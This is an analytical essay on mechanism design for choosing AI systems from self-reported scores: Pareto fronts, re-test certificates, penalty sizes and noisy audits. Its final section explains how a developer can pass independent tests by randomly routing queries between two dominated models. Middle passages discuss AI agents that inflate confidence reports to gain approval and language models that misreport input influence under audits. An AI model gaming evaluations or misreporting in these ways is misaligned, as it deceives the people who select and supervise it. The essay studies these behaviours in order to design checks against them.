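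The payments rely on monotonicity, which means that improving a winning offer never makes it lose. With the other offers fixed, a winning supplier then has a highest price at which it would still win, and the buyer pays it that price. Suppose two systems meet both limits, and their suppliers would accept $3 million and $4 million. The first supplier wins and receives $4 million, as in a second-price auction.

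The buyer has to choose the limits in advance, and these exclude much of the front. With both limits at 2, C qualifies but A and B do not. Grandoni and colleagues' mechanism uses an approximation of the Pareto front in its calculations but selects only one solution from it. Their general method may break each limit by a small percentage set in advance, which could be a problem for a safety requirement. For some classes of problem, they give methods that keep strictly to the limits.

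Their result also depends on which lies are possible. Suppliers may lie in either direction about cost, the main objective. On the criteria with limits, they may claim to be worse than they are but not better, because a buyer can discover afterwards that a supplier has failed to deliver what it promised, and in the model the supplier then faces an infinite penalty.

To show why they need this restriction, Grandoni and colleagues describe a buyer who wants to connect three sites with two links. Using numbers instead of their symbols, suppose the total delay must not exceed 10.

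| Link | True cost | True delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |

Only links 1 and 2 together meet the limit. If the owner of link 3 claims a delay of 10, links 2 and 3 appear to meet it at a lower cost, and the buyer chooses them. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the standard generalisation of the second-price auction, the buyer pays the owner of link 3 the apparent saving from not using link 1, which is 1. The owner has no costs, so the whole payment is profit from the lie. The network's true delay is five times the limit.

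The payments fail here because they depend only on cost, and the owner lied about delay. A developer whose system scores (3,1) could do the same by claiming (3,2) to meet a safety limit of 2. The payments can keep prices honest, but the buyer has to verify the scores that the limits apply to.

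## Which of the reported scores need to be checked?

Fees alone cannot make profit-seeking developers report true scores under Pareto selection, so the selector has to re-test at least some of the scores. If a re-test reveals the true score exactly and exclusion is the only penalty for a false report, the number of re-tests needed depends on the selection rule. Under some rules, one re-test is enough to keep a developer honest about all the criteria, while under others the selector has to re-test every one.

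### One test for two skills

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) begins with a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate knows their own skill in mathematics and in coding, and wants the firm to believe the total is high. Each skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The firm has time to test only one.

If the firm picks the test in advance, it learns nothing about the untested skill. If it lets the candidate pick, the candidate chooses their stronger skill, so the firm also learns that the untested one is weaker. But the firm can learn both skills exactly by asking what share of the candidate's total skill is in mathematics, then giving the mathematics test with that probability and the coding test otherwise. It works out the untested skill from the test result and the stated share.

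Take a candidate with 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. The true share is 75%.

| Share claimed for mathematics | Estimated total after a mathematics test | Estimated total after a coding test | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (true) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A false share raises the estimate after one test and lowers it after the other, and the two effects cancel out on average. So the candidate gains nothing by lying, and a candidate who dislikes risk does strictly better by telling the truth, which guarantees 0.8. Carroll and Egorov note the similarity to an earlier result that cheap talk can reveal all but one dimension; here, the single test reveals the remaining dimension.

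The same method works with any number of criteria. A developer reports all its scores, and the selector re-tests one, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the reported total. If that score is false, the selector treats the system as having scored zero on everything. Suppose a developer with true scores of (3,1) claims (3,3). The selector tests each criterion half the time, so the developer gets credit for 6 points half the time and 0 points the other half. Its average credit is 3 points, compared with 4 for an honest report. A platform that publishes scores could therefore re-test only one score per system, if developers gain equally from each published point on any criterion.

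### When is one check enough?

Admission to an approved list does not add up in this way. Let V(a) be what a developer gains if the selector believes that its score vector is a, with V = 0 for a system that scores zero on everything. Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two criteria, one check can make every developer honest exactly when

V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂)

for every possible vector.

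Developers who would gain the least from reporting honestly are the hardest to deter from lying. A developer whose true scores are (a₁, 0) can report (a₁, a₂) and go undetected if the selector tests the first criterion, which happens with probability p₁. Honest reporting would get it V(a₁, 0), so to deter the lie, p₁ × V(a₁, a₂) must be no more than V(a₁, 0). Similarly, to deter a developer at (0, a₂) from making the same report, p₂ × V(a₁, a₂) must be no more than V(0, a₂). Since p₁ + p₂ = 1, adding the two conditions gives the inequality V(a₁, a₂) ≤ V(a₁, 0) + V(0, a₂).

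| Rule | V(2,2) | V(2,0) | V(0,2) | Is one check enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain equals the sum of the scores | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Admit if either score is at least 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Admit if both scores are at least 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Under the "either" rule, the selector checks a score that the developer says is at least 2. If that score is true, the system qualifies whatever its other score is. Under the "both" rule, the developer of a system with scores (2,0) can claim (2,2), and the system qualifies whenever the selector checks the first score. The same lie works for a system with scores (0,2) whenever the selector checks the second. Neither system would qualify if its developer reported honestly, so any chance of success makes the lie worthwhile.

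A checklist of minimum scores is a "both" rule with more criteria. If there are ten minimums, a developer that meets nine can lie about the tenth, and the selector catches the lie only by testing that score. If exclusion is the only sanction, the selector has to re-test all ten every time.

For more than two criteria, the general condition compares V(a) with the values of partial vectors. Write a_S for the vector that keeps the scores in a set S of criteria and replaces the others with zero. One check is enough exactly when

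V(a) ≤ Σ λ_S V(a_S)

for every vector a and every choice of non-negative weights λ_S in which, for each criterion, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to 1. The condition holds when strengths are substitutes, so that a second strength adds less if the system already has the first. It fails when they are strict complements, as with a gain equal to the product of the scores.

Two practical difficulties remain even where the condition holds. The selector has to commit to testing before the reports arrive, because if it expects every report to be true, it has no reason to run a test afterward. Re-tests are also noisy, so a selector that treated every mismatch as a lie would exclude honest developers. According to Carroll and Egorov, asking for shares, as in the hiring example, works better with noisy tests than comparing a reported score with the tested one.

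### How many mistakes does a single check leave?

A selector that can make only one check may still want to make as few mistakes as possible. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies this problem for a listener who has to accept or reject a request and can check one of two facts.

Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 2 on both criteria, and three systems score (2,2), (2,1) and (1,2). Only the first qualifies. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule that checks only one score, the probabilities of a mistake on these three systems add up to at least 1.

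| Buyer's rule | Mistake on (2,2) | Mistake on (2,1) | Mistake on (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check coding | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check one at random | 0 | ½ | ½ |

This is because all three developers can send the same message, and every response by the buyer leads to a mistake. If the buyer rejects, it turns away the system at (2,2). If it accepts after checking coding, it would also accept the system at (2,1), and if it accepts after checking safety, it would also accept the system at (1,2).

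The best rule depends on how common each kind of system is, but it never needs more randomness than a fair coin. With two criteria, the overall error rate can always be kept to one third or less. If a share δ of systems qualify, rejecting everyone gives an error rate of δ, and checking one claim at random gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two values is largest when δ is one third, where both equal one third.

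The buyer can often do better. Suppose both scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a system qualifies when they total at least 1. A buyer that ignores the developer's message errs a quarter of the time. Asking the developer to demonstrate one score of at least two thirds cuts this to a sixth, the lowest error rate possible with one check. This rule doesn't use randomness, but randomness can help when there are three criteria. Suppose each criterion is a pass-or-fail test, all eight combinations of results are equally likely, and a system qualifies by passing at least two. If the buyer asks which two tests the system passes and checks one of them at random, it errs 3/16 of the time. The lowest possible error rate without randomness is 4/16.

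### Pareto selection needs one check for a record

The derivation here applies Carroll and Egorov's reasoning to Pareto selection and is not in their paper. Assume that the rivals' reports are true, all scores are positive, and a developer cares only about whether its system is selected. V is then 1 for a system on the Pareto front and 0 for any other.

Suppose A = (3,1) has rivals B = (1,3) and C = (2,2). A's coding score of 3 is a strict record, meaning it is higher than every rival's. If a re-test confirms the 3, A belongs on the front whatever its safety score is, so one check is enough, as under the "either" rule.

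The selector has to check both of C's scores, because C's report of (2, 2) contains no record. If the selector re-tests only coding, a system at (2, 0.5) can also report (2, 2) and get in, although A dominates it. If the selector re-tests only safety, a system at (0.5, 2) can get in the same way, although B dominates it. If the selector picks the test at random, each of these systems gets in half the time and loses nothing by trying.

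Checking one score is enough to show that no rival dominates the system if and only if the system's reported score on some criterion is better than every rival's, regardless of how many criteria there are. Otherwise, for every reported score, at least one rival matches or beats it, so confirming that score alone cannot rule out that the rival dominates the system.

### Certificates

For reports without a record, the selector needs a certificate, which is a smallest set of scores that, if true, proves that a system is not dominated. It can find one in two steps:

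1. For each rival on the front, list the criteria on which the report is higher than that rival's.
2. Choose the smallest set of criteria that includes at least one from every list.

Rivals off the front don't matter. If one of them dominated the system, so would whichever system on the front dominates that rival.

Suppose a newcomer reports (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) on three criteria.

| Rival on the front | Where the newcomer's report is higher |
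|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | First criterion |
| (1, 3, 3) | First criterion |
| (3, 1, 1) | Second criterion |

Only the first two scores need to be checked, and they form the certificate. The reference points also show this, because the newcomer's report exceeds the point (2,1,0), whose non-zero entries mark the two criteria to re-test. In general, among the reference points that the report exceeds, the one with the fewest non-zero entries gives the smallest certificate.

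A certificate needs only one score per rival on the front, so it never contains more scores than there are rivals on the front, or more than there are criteria. With 20 criteria and three rivals on the front, the selector needs at most three re-tests. The exception is a report identical to a rival's. The selector has to confirm every score in it because none is higher than the rival's.

With only two criteria, the selector can skip few checks. The two systems at the ends of the front, each with the best score on one criterion, need one check each, and every system between them needs two. If developers had reported the figures behind Arena's front of 11 models, the selector would have had to check 20 of the 22 scores.

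Checking only part of a certificate is not enough to deter lying, even if the selector chooses the part at random. Any smaller set of scores leaves some rival unbeaten, so a dominated system that has those scores could pass. Its developer might gain admission by lying and would lose nothing if the lie were caught.

The re-test can differ somewhat from the reported score. For C, it only has to show that both scores are above 1, so an error of a few tenths would not matter. A report of (2.9, 1.01) is much harder to confirm, because the safety score is only 0.01 above the same reference point. So if a system has several certificates of the same size, the selector should prefer the one with the widest margins.

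A certificate also remains valid if rivals have exaggerated their scores, because a system that beats a rival's inflated score on some criterion also beats the true one. However, exaggeration can mean that a larger certificate is needed or that none exists.

When there are few criteria, a computer can easily find a smallest certificate by trying every possible set, since even ten criteria give only 1,023. Planning the checks for a whole front is harder if each system's scores are known only to lie within a range. *Optimal Verification of a Minimum-Weight Basis in an Uncertainty Matroid* (2025) cites a proof that a general version of this problem is NP-hard.

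### Exclusions need more checks than admissions

A certificate proves that a system belongs on the front, but it does not prove that the systems rejected because of that system's reported scores should have been rejected. For example, A falsely reports (3, 2.5), which pushes C off the front. A's coding score of 3 is a true record, so A passes its one check and its false safety score goes unchecked.

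This did not count as a problem in the derivation above, which assumes that developers don't care which rivals get in. Under that assumption, A's developer neither gains nor loses from the lie. But if it would benefit from C's absence, it has a reason to lie, and checking its record won't stop it.

Before excluding system C because system A dominates it, the selector must check all of A's scores, since A does not dominate C if its true score on any criterion is lower than C's. The selector does not have to check C's scores as long as developers don't understate them. C's true scores are then no higher than its reported scores, so if A's true scores dominate C's reported scores, they also dominate C's true scores.

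The selector can settle the whole selection by re-testing every system on the reported front on every criterion, because one fully checked system can be enough to rule out many others. If a system fails, the selector removes it, recomputes the front and tests any systems that newly appear on it. With 100 honestly reported systems and independent random scores, this means re-testing about 10 of the 200 scores for two criteria and about 220 of the 500 for five.

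Deterring this kind of lie may take less testing than disproving it. System A belongs on the front and would lose its place if its developer were caught lying, so even an occasional check of its safety score might keep the developer honest. Deterring the developer of a dominated system with occasional checks requires a further penalty, such as a fine, because that system has no rightful place to lose.

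### Letting the seller point to its strengths

The rules so far assume that the selector commits in advance to what it will test and how it will respond. Ball and Gao study a buyer who doesn't commit to either. A product has several attributes, each either good or bad, and the buyer values it more if more of them are good. The seller can say anything without direct penalty. The buyer then checks one attribute and decides whether to buy at a fixed price.

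The seller's cheap talk can affect this yes-or-no decision only because it influences which attribute the buyer checks. In the equilibria that Ball and Gao construct, the seller names its k best attributes without ranking them or saying whether they are good. The buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good. The chance of a sale equals the share of named attributes that are good, so the seller does best to name its strongest ones.

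In their numerical example, the product has four attributes. The number of good attributes is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the product's value to the buyer equals that number. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| Attributes the seller names | Prices at which this is an equilibrium | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.67 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.33 to 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.67 to 2.33 | 60% |

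If the seller says nothing and the price is between 1 and 3, the buyer checks an attribute at random and buys half the time. Naming a single attribute raises the chance of a sale to 80%, because the check then fails only if every attribute is bad. But the buyer then learns less from a good result. Above a price of 1.67, the buyer prefers to check an attribute that the seller did not name, so the seller has to name more attributes to remain credible.

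Most of the benefit of checking the one named attribute, rather than checking at random, can go to the seller. At a price of 1.5, the buyer gains 0.8 on average from checking the named attribute and 0.75 from checking at random. At a price of 1.67, the buyer gains the same either way.

Ball and Gao also find that, at every price, a product with three good attributes sells on average at least three quarters as often as one with four, because its seller can imitate the better product and is caught only if the buyer checks the bad attribute. As in the checklist problem, a buyer who wants all four attributes but checks only one cannot keep out most of the products that have three. If the buyer can check several attributes, there are similar equilibria in which the buyer checks as many of the named attributes as possible and buys if enough of them are good.

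Developers can give only limited guidance of this kind under Pareto selection. A developer whose system has the record score on one criterion can name that criterion, and checking that score settles whether the system belongs on the front. C's developer has to name both criteria, because neither of C's scores is enough on its own to show that C belongs there.

### Who should choose which score to check?

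If the selector can check only one score, it might be safer not to let the developer choose which. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested this in a laboratory experiment based on Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, with 540 participants at the University of Nottingham.

In each round, a sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported them to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. The sender earned a point, worth 50 pence, whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half of the sessions, a hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11, and in the others if they added up to at least 9. Participants kept the same role for 30 rounds and changed partners at random.

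In one version of the game, the receiver saw neither card. In another, the receiver chose one to see after hearing the claim. In a third, the sender chose which card to show. In theory, the receiver can do equally well in the last two, although both also have equilibria that are worse for the receiver. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Total needed for a good hand | No check | Receiver chooses | Sender chooses | Best equilibrium with one check |
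|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 78% | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | 64% | 87% | 83% | 89% |

Seeing a card helped receivers a great deal, but it made no statistically significant difference who chose the card. Each version had only eight independent groups of participants for each total, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for receivers who chose the card themselves.

Checking a card did little to make senders honest. When the threshold for a good hand was 11, senders reported bad hands truthfully 12% of the time without a check, 19% when the receiver chose the card to check, and 20% when the sender chose it. Receivers made better decisions mainly because of what they saw on the card.

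The similar averages came from different behaviour. When senders chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time, and receivers judged mainly by whether it was high enough. When receivers chose, they checked the card with the higher claim only 65% of the time, apparently hoping to catch a lie, and judged mainly by whether the card matched the claim. In the games that needed 11, this led them to accept fewer bad hands with one high card (44%, compared with 68% when the sender chose), but they also accepted more bad hands with no high card (23%, compared with 14%).

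Burdea and colleagues also calculated how well other strategies would have done against the senders' actual claims in these games. One strategy was to check a random card and accept if the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim. This would have given the right decision 79% of the time. Another was to check the card with the higher claimed value, and accept only if that claim was true, the card was at least 7, and the claimed total was at least 11. This strategy, one of those that Glazer and Rubinstein recommend in their theory, would have been right 85% of the time, which is almost the best possible.

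These results concern a rule based on the total of two scores, where one high score is good evidence about the total. Under Pareto selection, it matters more who chooses what to test. A selector can safely let a developer choose which certificate to have tested, because any certificate that passes proves that the system belongs on the front. But the selector can't leave the choice to a developer whose report would exclude a rival. For example, A's developer would offer the true coding score of 3, and the selector would never test the false safety score that removed C.

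## How often must developers be re-tested, and how heavy must the penalty be?

If exclusion is the only penalty, the selector has to re-test every score in every certificate. A further penalty, such as a fine, lets the selector re-test less. How much less depends mainly on how large the penalty is relative to the value of admission, and on how reliably a re-test exposes a small lie.

### The deterrence condition

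Suppose admission is worth G to the developer of a dominated system. The selector detects a lie with probability d, then excludes the system and charges a penalty F. Lying brings the developer (1 − d)G − dF on average, and honesty brings nothing. Lying therefore stops paying when

d ≥ G / (G + F).

If the penalty equals the value of admission, the selector has to catch half of all lies. If the penalty is nine times that value, catching one lie in ten is enough. With no penalty beyond exclusion, the selector has to catch every lie (d = 1).

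*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the same condition for AI agents whose proposals another agent spot-checks. It adds a term for the cost of preparing each report, but the printed formula gives that term the wrong sign, because a lie that costs more to prepare takes less detection to deter.

The penalty can be a ban instead of a fine. Barring a developer from the next four selections costs it what it would have earned in them honestly. If its systems would be selected half the time, it loses 2G, and catching a third of lies is enough to deter it. If they would be selected a tenth of the time, it loses 0.4G, and the selector has to catch 71% of lies. A ban is therefore least effective against developers whose systems would rarely be selected honestly, and they have the most reason to lie.

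A delay in detection also weakens the penalty. If a developer has already earned a quarter of G by the time the selector removes its system, F must be at least a quarter of G to deter the lie, even if detection is certain.

A developer whose system belongs on the Pareto front could lose its place, worth G, and pay a fine, F, if it is caught exaggerating a score. If the exaggeration would gain it H by pushing a rival off the front, it has no expected gain from lying when the chance of being caught, d, is at least H / (H + G + F). For example, if removing the rival is worth a tenth as much as admission, catching one lie in eleven is enough, even without a fine.

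### Checking one score at random

If the selector re-tests one score at random from a certificate of m scores, the hardest lie to catch is a single false score. The selector catches it with probability 1/m, so the penalty has to be at least

F = (m − 1)G.

Suppose a system scores 2 on coding and 0.5 on safety, but its developer reports (2, 2) to join A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3) on the Pareto front. If the selector re-tests one of the two scores at random, it catches the lie half the time. If admission is worth $1 million and a caught developer loses it, a fine of $1 million removes the expected gain from lying.

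The selector can also skip some systems entirely. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty as a multiple of G.

| Scores in the certificate | One score re-tested in every system | One score in a quarter of systems | One score in a tenth of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 29 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 9 | 39 | 99 |

The same number of re-tests could instead cover whole certificates for fewer systems. If each certificate has five scores, re-testing one score in every system and re-testing all five in a fifth of the systems both catch a single false score 20% of the time. Re-testing one score in every system works better against developers who falsify several scores. It catches a developer who falsifies three of the five scores 60% of the time, while re-testing all five in a fifth of the systems still catches such a developer only 20%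 of the time.

### Fewer checks in exchange for some error

The selector can reduce re-tests further by giving weak applicants more than they deserve. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) derives the best way to do this when students take an exam at home and report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The teacher can call some of them in to retake it, and the paper first assumes that a retake reveals the true score exactly.

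The grading scheme must meet three requirements. No student may gain by lying, whatever the others report. An honest student must never get a grade below their true score. No grade may be lower than −ξ, where ξ is the harshest penalty available. Within those limits, the teacher wants few retakes and accurate grades.

The solution has a cutoff, γ. Students who report γ or less get a grade of γ without a check. The teacher checks a higher report t with probability

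(t − γ) / (t + ξ),

gives −ξ to anyone whose retake contradicts the report, and gives everyone else the grade they reported. A student who falsely claims t then gets t if unchecked and −ξ if checked, which averages exactly γ. Every student can get at least γ honestly, so no lie pays. With γ at zero, the formula is the deterrence condition again, with t as the gain and ξ as the penalty.

| Report | No penalty, γ = 0 | No penalty, γ = 0.5 | ξ = 1, γ = 0 | ξ = 1, γ = 0.5 |
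|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 17% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 38% | 44% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

No other scheme that meets the requirements can do better on both counts. Given any such scheme, we can raise its penalty for liars to the maximum. Let γ be the most that a liar can then expect. Honest students must get at least γ, so the scheme overgrades everyone whose true score is below γ. An unchecked student who reports t must get at least t, in case the report is honest. The teacher must therefore check that report at least as often as the formula requires, because otherwise a liar could expect more than γ by reporting t.

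Meir and colleagues apply the method to the 2013 US tax brackets. A person's grade is 1 if they pay no tax and 0 if they lose all their income to tax. Nobody's true grade was below 0.6. If the cutoff were 0.6 and cheats were taxed 100% of their income, the authority would audit 30% of people and make no errors. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 caps everyone's tax at 25% of income. The authority would then audit 14.6% of people, with an average error of 0.3% of income.

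These savings are possible because even the highest-taxed people are entitled to keep most of their income. Meir and colleagues prove that a teacher who wants no errors and cannot penalize anyone below zero must check every student if some students' true grade is zero. Admission to a Pareto front is like this case, because a dominated system is entitled to nothing. If the selector admitted dominated systems by lottery with probability γ, it could re-test each certificate in full with probability (1 − γ)G / (G + F) and still deter lying. But with no penalty, the selector would have to admit half of the dominated systems to halve the re-tests.

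The rule for distributing the benefit also affects how many checks are needed, because it determines how much someone can gain by lying. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) shows this for dividing a sum among people whose claims add up to more than the sum. Suppose two people share 6, and each is entitled to either 4 or 8. If they split it in proportion to their claims, someone who is owed 4 gains 1 by claiming 8. If they split it equally, with neither getting more than they claim, both get 3 and neither can gain by exaggerating. The paper proves that this equal rule needs the fewest audits on average when there are two possible claim sizes and checks are exact. Pareto selection is at the opposite extreme, because a developer who exaggerates a score by a fraction of a point can gain the whole value of admission.

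### When re-tests are noisy

A benchmark re-test rarely gives exactly the reported score, even if the report was honest. Suppose a system can answer 79% of questions correctly and its developer claims 81%. The selector re-tests it on 500 new questions and penalises the developer if the system gets 390 or fewer right (78%). This catches the lie only 31% of the time, so the penalty has to be at least 2.2G even if the selector re-tests every system. The same rule also penalises a developer who honestly reports 81% about 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.16G.

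Longer tests can detect smaller exaggerations, but Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) note in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². At these scores, the selector needs about 4,300 questions to catch 95% of two-point exaggerations while wrongly accusing 5% of honest developers, and about 17,300 to do the same for one-point exaggerations.

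The selector can avoid having to decide who lied by using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that pays according to both the report and the later result, and whose average payment is highest when the report equals the true average result. One example pays 2sx − x² for a report of x and a result of s. If the system's true score is t, the average payment is

2tx − x² = t² − (x − t)²,

so a developer loses the square of its exaggeration. It needs no exact match between the report and the re-test, because errors in the re-test cancel out on average.

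Such a rule fails if it applies only to re-tested systems, because the others still gain from exaggerating. Meir and colleagues therefore choose the checks and grades so that the average grade over checked and unchecked cases follows a scoring rule. In their simplest version, the teacher checks a report of x with probability x. An unchecked student gets x + ¼, and a checked one gets 2s − ¾. The average grade is ¼ + t² − (x − t)², which is highest when the student reports honestly (x = t).

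When retakes are noisy, the teacher must check many more students to grade as accurately. If true scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the teacher checks half of the students and overgrades them by 0.083 on average. With exact retakes and the same maximum penalty of ¾, the earlier mechanism would achieve that accuracy by checking 11%. Reducing the error further requires more checks or heavier penalties. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, without grades below zero, no mechanism does better than a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

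### When the same report decides admission

Scoring rules reward accuracy, but a developer may care more about having its system selected. Lovén and Tarkoma study this conflict in the supervision of AI agents. An agent reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and a supervisor uses the same report to decide whether to let the agent act.

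If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, a small exaggeration always benefits the agent. The penalty is the square of the exaggeration, while the gain is roughly proportional to it, so the gain is larger when the exaggeration is small. If approval rose in a straight line, every agent would exaggerate by the same amount under this squared scoring rule, and the supervisor could correct for it. But with a straight-line rule, the supervisor cannot approve every good action and reject every bad one. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if such perfect sorting is possible, the supervisor's best approval rule is never a straight line, so the best rule itself causes the misreporting.

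The supervisor can still make the right decisions by raising the approval threshold. Suppose an action deserves approval if it has at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of the score. The agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the supervisor sets the threshold at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, only agents whose true chance of success is at least 0.4 will find it worthwhile to reach it.

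| True chance of success | Report with the bar at 0.4 | Decision | Report with the bar at 0.7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Approve (wrong) | 0.2 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Approve | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Approve | 0.8 | Approve |

The supervisor needs to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, but not how common good and bad actions are. The approach fails if this relative value is above 0.36, because an agent slightly less than 40% confident that an action is good would then gain by claiming certainty.

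The raised bar also leaves the reports false, since every agent whose true score is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. That does no harm when the supervisor only needs a yes or no. But Pareto selection also compares each system's report with its rivals' reports, so inflated reports would exclude honest systems. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the conflict between accuracy and approval persists with several criteria, but they make their claim about the raised bar only for a single score.

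### Limited places and capped penalties

Economists have studied a related problem in which a selector has a fixed number of places and cannot charge for them. Each applicant has a single value to the selector, known only to the applicant. These models fit a fixed-size shortlist better than a Pareto front, whose size depends on the scores.

A selector with only one place to award can manage with at most one check and no fine. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that in the best mechanism the selector chooses a favoured applicant and a threshold. If nobody else reports a value above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the place unchecked. Otherwise, the selector checks the applicant whose report is highest after subtracting the cost of the check, and awards them the place if the report is true.

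Suppose each applicant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and a check costs 0.02. Under the formula, the selector should check only if someone other than the favoured applicant reports more than 0.2. With three applicants, the selector avoids a check 4% of the time. If a check costs 0.08, the cutoff rises to 0.4 and the selector avoids a check 16% of the time. Honesty remains a best choice even for an applicant who knows all the rivals' values, because nobody who lies can win without being checked.

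The selector does worse if it learns the winner's value only after awarding the prize and cannot take all of it back. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) assumes the selector can take back only a share c of the prize. A liar who wins keeps the rest, so the weakest applicant must have at least 1 − c times the strongest applicant's chance of winning. Otherwise, the weakest applicant would do better by posing as the strongest.

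When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone who reports a value above a bar, adds a random fraction of the others, and picks the winner from the shortlist at random. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c is 75%, their formulas give a bar of two thirds. The winner's average value is also two thirds, compared with one half for a pure lottery. This average is the same with three applicants or three hundred, even though the best of three hundred would be worth almost 1, so attracting more applicants can't replace a heavier penalty.

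Lotteries also help a selector that has more places than checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) gives an example with three applicants, two places and one check, again with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the best mechanism, an applicant that reports more than about 0.45 gets a place if its report is one of the two highest. One that reports between 0.35 and 0.45 gets a place on merit only if its report is the highest. The selector checks one of these winners at random and gives out any remaining places by lottery.

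The total value of the two winners averages 1.223, compared with 1.25 if the selector knew every value and 1 if it chose at random. One check therefore achieves almost 90% of the possible improvement. But under the lottery, weak applicants report honestly only if they are unsure of their rivals' values. An applicant that knew both rivals had values above 0.45 and higher than its own would have no chance of winning honestly, so it would claim a high value and hope not to be checked. This is a serious weakness because AI developers often know their rivals' published scores.

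Developers also release models at different times, so a selector may have to decide on one before it sees the next. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) studies applicants who arrive one by one when places outnumber the remaining checks. In its mechanism, the selector either admits the current applicant unchecked, to save the check for later, or checks the applicant if the report is above a cutoff and rejects the applicant otherwise.

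### Should the reports decide what to re-test?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, found that concentrating re-tests on the most impressive claims can invite distortion. In their setting, a language model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor can check only some of these claims, by changing a part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

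The researchers first simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. When the chance of a check was proportional to the influence claimed, the agent reported 63.1% of influences truthfully and the rest as zero. It reported all of them truthfully when the chance of a check did not depend on the report. Making 10% of the checks independent of the report raised the truthful share to about 98%.

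Five commercial language models usually made the same choices when given the expected payoff of each report. They adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule.

The agent here has an incentive to under-report, because it gains nothing from claiming a large influence. Each check is noisy, so even an honest claim loses points on average if the auditor checks it, and a claim of zero avoids the check. Developers usually want to report high scores, so Meir and colleagues can check higher reports more often without discouraging honesty. Their first mechanism also relies on exact retakes, which never penalise an honest student.

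A developer may have a similar reason to understate scores when re-tests are noisy and penalties are fixed. If the selector mainly re-tests the highest scores, the developer of a system that leads on several criteria can secure the system's place with one leading score and understate the others to reduce the risk of a wrongful penalty. The selector may then fail to exclude rivals that the system actually dominates.

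Re-tests chosen at random, regardless of the reports, also cover scores outside the certificates, such as the false safety score that A used to push C off the Pareto front.

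## Can a developer pass independent tests by mixing several systems?

A service can offer several models under one name and route each of the tester's questions to one of them. An independent test then measures the mixture rather than any single model, so a mixture of two models can pass even if the selector would reject each one on its own.

Suppose A = (3,1) and B = (1,3) are again on the Pareto front. A developer has two models, with true scores of (2.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 2.9). A dominates the first and B dominates the second. If the service flips a fair coin for each query to choose which model answers, its average scores are (1.9, 1.9). This beats A on safety and B on coding, so neither dominates it. The developer has not improved either model or reported a false number, and a longer test would confirm the result.

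Mixing systems works for any score that is an average over queries. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that choosing randomly between two policies gives the weighted average of their error rates and costs. Services that combine models are common. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them.

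### Licences that pay according to the evidence

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test AI services only from the outside. An ordinary pass mark attracts developers of non-compliant systems because some of those systems pass by luck. If 5% pass, applying is worthwhile whenever admission is worth more than twenty times the entry fee.

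In their mechanism, the developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu before the test. The licence sets how much the developer may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. The menu has to meet two conditions:

- A non-compliant developer cannot expect to earn more than the fee from any licence.
- A compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one.

Non-compliant developers then stay out by choice and compliant ones enter, which Singh and colleagues call a perfect market outcome.

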